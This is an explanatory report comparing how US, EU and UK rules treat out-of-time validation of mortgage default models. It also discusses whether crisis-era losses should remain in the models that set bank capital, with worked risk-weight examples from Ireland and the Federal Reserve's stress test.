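Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have also begun to set conditions for lenders' own systems. A Freddie Mac update that took effect on 3 March 2026 requires transparency and accountability in AI and machine learning. (Orrick's *FHFA announces AI governance framework in bulletin* (2025) attributes the update to FHFA, but another law firm, Cooley, describes it as part of Freddie Mac's guide for lenders.) Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* reports that Fannie Mae followed with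 similar requirements from 6 August. Both sets of rules are contract terms for companies that want to sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac or service loans for them, and they concern governance more than the accuracy of default predictions.

Regulation B, an older federal rule that covers both banks and nonbanks, does address accuracy. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. A lender may use an applicant's age in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound. To qualify, the lender must have built the system using data on people who applied for credit "within a reasonable preceding period of time", and must periodically revalidate it and adjust it to maintain its predictive ability.

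The regulation sets no number of years, but in 2026 it would be hard to argue that applicants from 2006 to 2009 meet that description on their own. A lender that leaves age out of its score doesn't have to meet this standard, so the rule only partly fills the gap.

The gap in supervision is widest for loans that are not sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac or insured by a government agency. A nonbank that lends based on bank statements and sells the loans into private-label securities may use its own default model without a federal supervisor reviewing how it was tested. State regulators license these companies, and investors can ask for test results, as they could before 2008.

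### The EU's capital rules

Binding validation rules apply to European banks that have permission to calculate capital from their own estimates of PD and LGD. The main text is the Capital Requirements Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2013 and has since amended. Four of its articles are relevant to out-of-time testing.

Article 174 requires the data behind a model to be representative of the bank's actual borrowers, and requires regular validation that includes testing outputs against outcomes. Article 175, on documentation, requires a bank to establish "a rigorous statistical process including out-of-time and out-of-sample performance tests" and to record the circumstances in which the model doesn't work well. This is the clearest legal requirement for an out-of-time test in the texts compared here.

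Article 179 also requires that the lending standards in force when the data were generated be comparable with the bank's current standards, and that the economic conditions behind the data be relevant to current and foreseeable ones. Loans made in 2006 without proof of income clearly fail the first requirement for a bank that now verifies every income. They may still meet the second, since a fall in house prices is always foreseeable to some degree.

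Under Article 185, a bank must compare actual default rates with estimated PDs for each rating grade at least once a year, using data that cover as long a period as possible. If the actual rate falls outside the expected range, the bank must analyse why. The bank's standards for judging a deviation must allow for the business cycle, so a deviation in one bad year doesn't automatically invalidate the model.

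If actual defaults stay above a bank's estimates, the bank must raise the estimates, but the article does not require it to lower them if defaults stay below. Kiefer and Mayock's results illustrate this, although their models predict default over 24 months and the regulation uses one year. Their 2006 model predicted a default rate of 7.4% for 2007 loans, and the actual rate was 11.8%. A bank with that result would have to raise its estimates if the underestimation continued. Their 2007 model predicted 6.6% for 2015 loans, when the actual rate was 1.4%. In that case a bank would have to explain the difference but could leave its estimates unchanged.

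The asymmetry makes sense for a capital rule, because underestimating losses threatens depositors, while overestimating them mostly costs the bank money. But it means that passing a supervisor's back-test is weak evidence that a PD is accurate enough for pricing. The statistical test for PDs in the European Central Bank's template for reporting validation results also detects only estimates that are too low.

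In 2017 the European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU supervisors, published guidelines on estimating PD and LGD. They distinguish between the data a bank uses to rank borrowers and the data it uses to set the overall level of risk, and the bank should assess how representative each is. The distinction suits mortgage data because the effect of credit scores has been steadier than the overall default rate.

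The guidelines also tell banks to review their estimates every year and check whether adding the newest data would change them materially. A bank with a model of 2006 to 2009 loans would refit it with later cohorts and compare the two sets of PDs. A large difference is a warning even if the old model has passed its back-tests. To set the overall level of its PDs, the bank needs data from a mix of good and bad years. Where the data are deficient, it must correct the estimate and add a margin for the remaining uncertainty. The requirement for bad years keeps crisis losses in many European models, which affects how much capital banks must hold.

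The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and explains how it applies these rules in its *Guide to internal models*. The guide is not law, but a bank that needs the central bank's permission to use a model has good reason to follow it. The July 2025 edition added a section on machine learning. A bank should be able to explain such a model adequately, and the model's performance should justify its complexity. For a mortgage model, a bank could fairly show that the complexity is justified by comparing boosted trees with a logistic regression on a later period, since the trees' advantage on randomly held-back loans may not last.

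### The Bank of England's principles

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, put its model-risk principles into effect in May 2024. They apply to banks and building societies with permission to use internal models for capital, and cover all of those firms' important models, including those that approve and price loans. The EU's validation rules, by contrast, cover only models used for capital.

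The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model performs poorly. They resemble the 2011 US guidance more than its replacement, particularly in their emphasis on validation by people who did not build the model. A bank is supposed to define acceptable performance in advance, monitor the model against that standard, and escalate the problem if the model falls short.

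One principle covers both overlays, which the Bank calls post-model adjustments, and restrictions on using a weak model. Firms need a consistent process for making overlays, documenting them and deciding when to remove them. The principles leave the choice of statistical tests largely to each bank. They are supervisory expectations rather than rules, but British supervisors have not ruled out criticising a bank that ignores them.

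### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead regulates credit scoring because of its effect on the applicant. It classes AI systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The Act's introductory text also excludes systems that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The same boosted-tree model could therefore be high-risk when used to decide whether to approve a mortgage, but not when used to calculate the capital for that loan. It is less clear whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

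Several duties for high-risk systems concern changes over time. The developer must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The system must perform consistently throughout its life, and the developer must keep collecting performance data after release. A lender must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and monitor it during use.

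None of these duties mentions an out-of-time test, but a developer could hardly show consistent performance over a system's life without one. A model trained only on crisis loans would also be difficult to defend as representative of today's applicants. Unlike the capital rules, the accuracy standard applies to overstated as well as understated risk. A model that greatly overstates the risk of default protects the bank but harms the applicants it turns down.

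These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027.

### Out-of-time testing in each text

| Text | Legal force | Position on out-of-time testing |
|---|---|---|
| US interagency guidance, 2011 | Guidance, withdrawn in April 2026 | Recommended back-testing on a period not used in development; hold-out samples were no substitute |
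| US interagency guidance, 2026 | Guidance, mainly for banks above $30 billion; no criticism for non-compliance alone | Names it as an option |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Aid for examiners, mainly for generative and agentic AI | Leaves the choice of tests to the bank and the examiner's judgement |
| FHFA supplement, 2022 | Guidance for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks | Recommends tracking performance through the business cycle, with alert levels |
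| Regulation B | Binding on lenders that use age in a credit score | Requires reasonably recent applicants and periodic revalidation; leaves the method open |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation | Binding on banks that use their own models for capital | Requires it, along with yearly comparisons of actual and predicted defaults; sets no minimum gap |
| European Banking Authority guidelines, 2017 | Guidelines that supervisors and banks must make every effort to follow | Recommend a yearly check of whether new data would change the estimates |
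| European Central Bank guide, 2025 | The supervisor's reading of the EU rules | Builds on the regulation's requirement; expects performance to justify complexity |
| Bank of England principles, in effect since 2024 | Supervisory expectations for banks with approved capital models | Recommend testing and monitoring against set standards; leave the method largely open |
| EU AI Act | Binding; credit-scoring duties due to start on 2 December 2027 | Requires testing and consistent performance over the system's life; doesn't name the test |

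## Should crisis losses stay in the models that set bank capital?

A lender setting interest rates needs to know how many borrowers are likely to default over the next few years, while a supervisor setting capital needs to know whether the bank would survive if far more did. If 0.6% of mortgages default in a normal year and the capital model uses 1.35%, the model overpredicts defaults by 125% in most years. That would be a serious fault in a pricing model, but a capital model has to allow for the higher default rates of a downturn.

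This defence covers only the overall level of predicted risk. If a capital model ranks loans incorrectly by risk, the bank still has an incentive to make the loans whose risk is understated, however much capital is required in total.

### From yearly default rates to a risk weight

A bank's required capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. With a requirement of 8% and a risk weight of 30%, a €100,000 mortgage needs €2,400 of capital. Banks with permission to use their own models put their estimates of PD and LGD into a formula from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. For mortgages it is:

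Risk weight = 12.5 × LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × 3.09) / √0.85) − PD]

This formula uses the single-factor model of correlated defaults from the section on testing, with a correlation of 0.15 and the economy in its worst year out of a thousand. It subtracts the PD at the end because a bank is supposed to cover ordinary losses from reserves and income.

The PD in the formula is a long-run average of one-year default rates, taken over a period with a suitable mix of good and bad years. The formula converts that average into a crisis default rate. It doesn't do the same for LGD, so EU rules require banks to supply a downturn LGD, which is the LGD for loans that default in bad economic conditions. A bank uses its long-run average LGD instead if that is higher. *Risk Weights on Irish Mortgages* (Lyons and Rice, 2022) explains that banks unable to identify a severe enough downturn add 15 percentage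 points to their long-run average LGD.

Suppose a bank has 20 years of records. In 15 of them 0.6% of its mortgages defaulted, and in the five crisis years the rates were 2%, 4%, 5%, 4% and 3%. The long-run average is:

(15 × 0.6 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 20 = 1.35%

The table shows how the treatment of the crisis years changes the result, with an LGD of 20% throughout.

| Treatment of the five crisis years | Long-run average PD | Risk weight | Capital for a €100,000 loan |
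|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as five years in 20 | 1.35% | 31% | €2,440 |
| Counted as five years in 40 | 0.98% | 25% | €1,970 |
| Dropped | 0.60% | 18% | €1,420 |

Dropping the crisis losses cuts the capital by 42%. A bank that believes such crises come once in 40 years rather than once in 20 can instead keep the losses and give them less weight (middle row). Twenty years of records can't show which frequency is right.

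### Why Irish mortgages have high risk weights

Crisis losses were still affecting Irish banks' capital in 2021. Lyons and Rice, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland, found that performing Irish mortgages (those not in default) had an average modelled risk weight of 29% that June, more than twice the reported European average. If required capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets, an Irish bank needed about €2,320 of capital for a €100,000 mortgage, compared with €1,072 at the European average.

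Part of the gap came from very low risk weights in other countries. Swedish banks' models produced an average risk weight of 4% because Swedish mortgages had long caused almost no losses. Sweden's supervisor considered this too low for the risk to the wider financial system and imposed a minimum of 25%. After adjusting for such minimums in several countries, Lyons and Rice put the EU median at 16.3%. Ireland's figure was about 1.8 times that.

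Both inputs to the formula were above average in Ireland. On the PD side, loans made before the country's financial crisis accounted for 85% of the mortgage defaults between 2018 and 2021. By June 2021, loans made before 2010 were only 40% of the performing balance at the three banks in the table below. Comparing the two percentages exaggerates the difference in risk, because the 85% is a share of the number of loans, the 40% is a share of the amount owed, and older loans have smaller remaining balances. Older loans also made up more of the total in 2018 than in 2021. They were still clearly riskier, and the banks' models gave them higher PDs.

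| Year of origination | Share of balance | Average PD | Average LGD | Average risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 40% | 2.3% | 20% | 30% |
| 2010–2015 | 14% | 0.7% | 20% | 16% |
| 2016–2021 | 45% | 0.9% | 26% | 26% |

Lyons and Rice expected risk weights to fall gradually as borrowers repaid the old loans and new ones replaced them. The table suggests this effect is small. The newest loans have less than half the PD of the oldest, but their higher LGD offsets most of the benefit. If loans like those of 2016 to 2021 replaced every loan made before 2010, the average risk weight would fall by only about 1.6 percentage points (40% of the four-point difference). LGD is probably higher on the newest loans because their borrowers have repaid less of their debt.

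The risk weight for all modelled mortgages, including those in default, had already fallen from 43% in March 2014 to 31% in June 2021. Over those years, banks resolved many defaulted loans and the economy recovered. Most of the banks also introduced new models, so the fall doesn't measure how much safer the loans became.

### Paying for slow repossession

Irish banks generally base their downturn LGD on loans that defaulted between 2009 and 2013. Lyons and Rice attribute the high losses mainly to the time it took to resolve the defaults, even though house prices fell further in Ireland than in the other countries they compared.

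At the peak in September 2013, borrowers were at least 90 days behind on 12.9% of home mortgage accounts, or about 100,000 loans. The banks didn't have the staff or systems to handle so many arrears. At first they mostly offered temporary relief, and they repossessed few homes. A 2011 court decision, the Dunne judgment, effectively prevented repossession in certain cases, and a full legal process could take 42 months, compared with 18 in the UK. Of the loans that defaulted from 2009 to 2011, 62% were still in default in 2015 and 13% in June 2021.

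Delay raises the LGD even if the borrower eventually pays everything. European banks must discount later payments at a standard market interest rate plus five percentage points. In an example from Lyons and Rice, a borrower defaults in 2011 and later pays all the arrears with interest. The loan has an LGD of 12% if this happens after four years and 28% if it takes ten. These figures are what one would get if the discount rate exceeded the loan's own interest rate by about 3.2% a year:

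1 − 0.968⁴ ≈ 12%

1 − 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 28%

House prices affected losses less than expected because the banks repossessed few homes, and most repossessions took place after prices had recovered strongly. The Irish downturn loss given default (LGD) therefore largely reflects how slowly banks and courts dealt with defaults. Lyons and Rice estimate that cutting it by 4.3 percentage points, to the European average, would lower the risk weight on performing mortgages by about a fifth.

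A faster system for resolving defaults would justify a lower LGD, but its speed in a good year is weak evidence of its speed in a crisis. A bank that resolves a few hundred defaults in two years might take much longer with tens of thousands.

### Permanent TSB's new models

In January 2026 the Central Bank of Ireland approved new mortgage models for Permanent TSB (PTSB), one of the country's main retail banks. According to RTÉ's *Central Bank approves PTSB's IRB Mortgage Models*, the models lower the average risk weight on PTSB's mortgages from 36.4% to 32.8%, based on its loans at the end of June 2025.

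The change reduces the bank's risk-weighted assets from about €10.9 billion to €10.2 billion. Its main capital ratio, which is shareholders' capital divided by risk-weighted assets, rises from 15.5% to 16.6%, although the bank has no more capital than before. At the required ratio of 10.69%, the bank now needs about €3,510 of shareholders' capital for a €100,000 mortgage with the average risk weight, down from €3,890. In total, the new models reduce the capital it needs by about €0.1 billion.

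PTSB's chief executive credited the bank's strategy, its careful approach to credit risk and the quality of its assets. The lower average could come from safer loans, a smaller weight on the crisis years or a lower LGD, and the headline figures don't separate these effects. The new average is still above the 31% average across AIB, Bank of Ireland and PTSB in June 2021, so the approval doesn't mean that crisis losses no longer affect Irish capital requirements.

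International reforms limit how far any bank's models can reduce its required capital. Under the "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the supervisors' standard risk weights. In the 2021 Irish data, mortgages under the standard approach had an average risk weight of 36%, so the floor for a bank that held only mortgages like these would be an average risk weight of about 26%. Lyons and Rice expected the floor to narrow the gap between risk weights in Ireland and other countries, mostly by raising them elsewhere.

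### The Federal Reserve's mortgage model

In the United States, crisis losses affect the capital of large banks through the Federal Reserve's stress test, which sets each bank's "stress capital buffer". Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and the dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%.

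The model for first-lien mortgages, which are repaid first when a home is sold, estimates LGD in two stages. It first predicts how long a defaulted loan will take to liquidate, using inputs such as the current LTV, the borrower's credit score and the change in state unemployment. It then uses that time and other facts about the loan and the economy to predict the loss.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the first stage didn't work well on later data. For loans liquidated in recent years, it tended to predict longer delays than occurred, and therefore higher losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (2025) also describes this stage as complicated and not very sensitive to its inputs.

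The proposed replacement is a single delay for every loan, set at the 75th percentile of delays among loans liquidated from 2005 to 2019. That period includes the foreclosure backlog that followed the crisis, and the high percentile deliberately adds a margin. The Federal Reserve kept the older loans in the data despite the overprediction. Using only recent loans would have suited a forecast of next year's losses better than a test of a severe recession.

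A second proposal would stop counting unpaid interest and the cost of waiting for the sale as mortgage losses, partly because the model of banks' revenue may already include them. Ireland's loss given default (LGD), by contrast, includes a large charge for waiting. The same ten-year delay could therefore affect capital quite differently in the two systems.

The Federal Reserve also proposed applying the same percentage fall in house prices everywhere, rather than assuming that the places hit hardest in the past will be hit hardest again. The 2025 model used historical correlations to convert the national fall into a separate fall for each area. Suppose national prices fall by 30%, and the correlations imply a fall of 45% in one state and 18% in another. An LTV of 90% would rise to 164% in the first state and 110% in the second. Under the proposal, it would rise to 129% in both.

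Good evidence supports this change. Among loans made in 1983 and 1984, those in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma had unusually heavy losses, while the worst states in the later national crash included Nevada and Florida. But a uniform fall gives a bank that lends mostly in an overbuilt city the same price scenario as one that lends where homes are scarce. The model's weights would still come from state or county data, so it would still use local crashes to estimate how borrowers respond to falling prices.

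The proposal would make a similar change for states where foreclosure has to go through the courts, which usually takes longer. The 2025 model projects higher losses for loans in those states. The proposal would instead apply the portfolio average to every loan, partly because it is sometimes unclear which states belong in this group. If 40% of loans were in such states, the model would treat every loan as having a 40% chance of being in one.

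### What the Federal Reserve decided

The 2026 stress test mostly used the 2025 models while the Federal Reserve considered public comments. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) lists three notable updates, none of which concerns first-lien mortgages. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that reflected the comments.

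The final rules followed on 30 September. The Board voted 6–1 to ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028, according to a Chinese financial news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. The one dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

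These rules determine how the Federal Reserve will consult on its models and use the results. The source does not mention a decision on the single liquidation delay or the other mortgage proposals, and approval of the new procedure doesn't by itself show that the Federal Reserve adopted them.

### The case for keeping the losses

In 2026, a bank that used only the latest ten years of mortgage data would have no record of a national fall in house prices. Its models could pass every yearly comparison with actual defaults and still set capital too low for the next crash. Similarly, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing OFHEO's stress test until the government had to rescue them.

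Sweden's experience also supports keeping crisis losses in the models. Its banks had a long record without a mortgage crisis, and from that record their models produced a risk weight of 4%. The supervisor then had to choose a minimum by judgment, and it chose 25%. Ireland's 29% isn't far above that, and it is at least based on losses that occurred.

Keeping crisis losses in the models may also cost borrowers less than the gap in risk weights suggests. For a €100,000 loan, the Irish bank in the earlier comparison needs €1,248 more capital than a bank with the average European risk weight. If shareholders' money costs the bank seven percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra cost is about €87 a year, or 0.09 percentage points on the mortgage rate. Banks' full capital requirements are above the 8% used here, so the real cost would be higher, perhaps double, but still small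 compared with the cost of rescuing a bank.

### The case for adjusting them

When crisis losses stay in the models, today's borrowers pay for losses on other people's loans, some of which would not be approved now. If a bank has stopped lending without checking incomes, its old default rates overstate how many of its current loans would default in the same recession. A high capital charge on safe mortgages can also push a bank towards riskier lending for which its models set less capital relative to the risk.

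The earlier 20-year example shows how a bank could adjust for this. In the five crisis years, an average of 3.6% of loans defaulted annually. Suppose 30% of the loans had unverified incomes and defaulted at 6.4% a year, while the other 70% defaulted at 2.4%. If the bank now verifies every income, the best estimate for a repeat of the crisis is 2.4% a year, and the long-run average becomes:

(15 × 0.6 + 5 × 2.4) / 20 = 1.05%

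The risk weight falls from 31% to 26%, but it would fall to 18% if the bank excluded the crisis years entirely. Most of the crisis effect remains in the 26% figure because borrowers with verified incomes also defaulted four times as often in those years as in normal ones.

Banks have asked for more distinctions of this kind. In a joint letter on the Federal Reserve's proposals, the trade group SIFMA (2026) called for models that divide loans into finer groups and respond more to differences in risk. The request serves its members' interest in lower capital requirements, but finer grouping is sound where the crisis records contain enough defaults in each group. The request also conflicts with the move towards one liquidation delay and one price path for every loan.

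The Federal Reserve has proposed a similar compromise for its credit-card model. It would add data up to June 2023 and include a separate term for how government support weakened the link between unemployment and default in 2020 and 2021. The model could then be fitted to data from those years without becoming less sensitive to unemployment in a normal recession. A mortgage model could use a similar term for low-documentation loans from the boom.

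### Evidence that could decide the question

The dispute is largely about how much of the crisis loss came from bad lending and how much from falling house prices and lost incomes. Low default rates on recent loans aren't enough to settle this, because most of these loans have never been through a housing crash. Irish loans made from 2010 to 2015 had an average probability of default of 0.7%, which could reflect stricter lending, several years of rising house prices, or both.

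A better test would be how loans that meet today's standards performed in the last crash. Ireland has limited mortgages relative to income and home value since 2015. Its banks could identify the loans from before 2009 that would have met those limits and had properly documented incomes, then compare their default rate from 2009 to 2013 with that of the other loans. If 1% of the first group defaulted each year and 5% of the second, most of the losses came from lending that has ended, and a large reduction would be reasonable. If the rates were 3% and 4%, even careful lending would leave banks exposed to a similar crash.

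Among the performing Irish loans in the table, those made before 2010 had an average loan-to-income ratio of 3.4 at closing, compared with 2.8 for those made from 2016 to 2021. The average LTV was 67% for the older loans and 69% for the newer ones. Recent borrowers may therefore find their payments easier to afford, but they didn't start with more equity. These averages leave out old loans that had defaulted or been repaid by 2021, so they probably understate how much lending has improved.

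The American evidence suggests that a large part of the losses would recur if house prices fell as far again. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to boom-year data, and when given the actual fall in prices, it predicted most of the later foreclosures among subprime buyers. A decline in lending standards may explain some of the rest, especially among those who bought in 2005.

Banks and supervisors also need evidence on how far house prices could fall. They could compare prices with rents and incomes before past crashes in several countries, and check whether similar ratios were followed by similar falls. If current ratios are much lower than before 2008, that supports a milder scenario than the last crisis, but not removing crisis data from the estimate of how borrowers respond to falling prices.

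For LGD, the useful evidence would come from a period with many defaults. A supervisor could require each bank to show how many defaulted loans its staff can restructure or foreclose on in a year, then calculate how long the bank would take to clear a backlog as large as 2013's. A bank that can handle 10,000 cases a year would need ten years to clear 100,000 defaults, even if it resolves its few current defaults within months.
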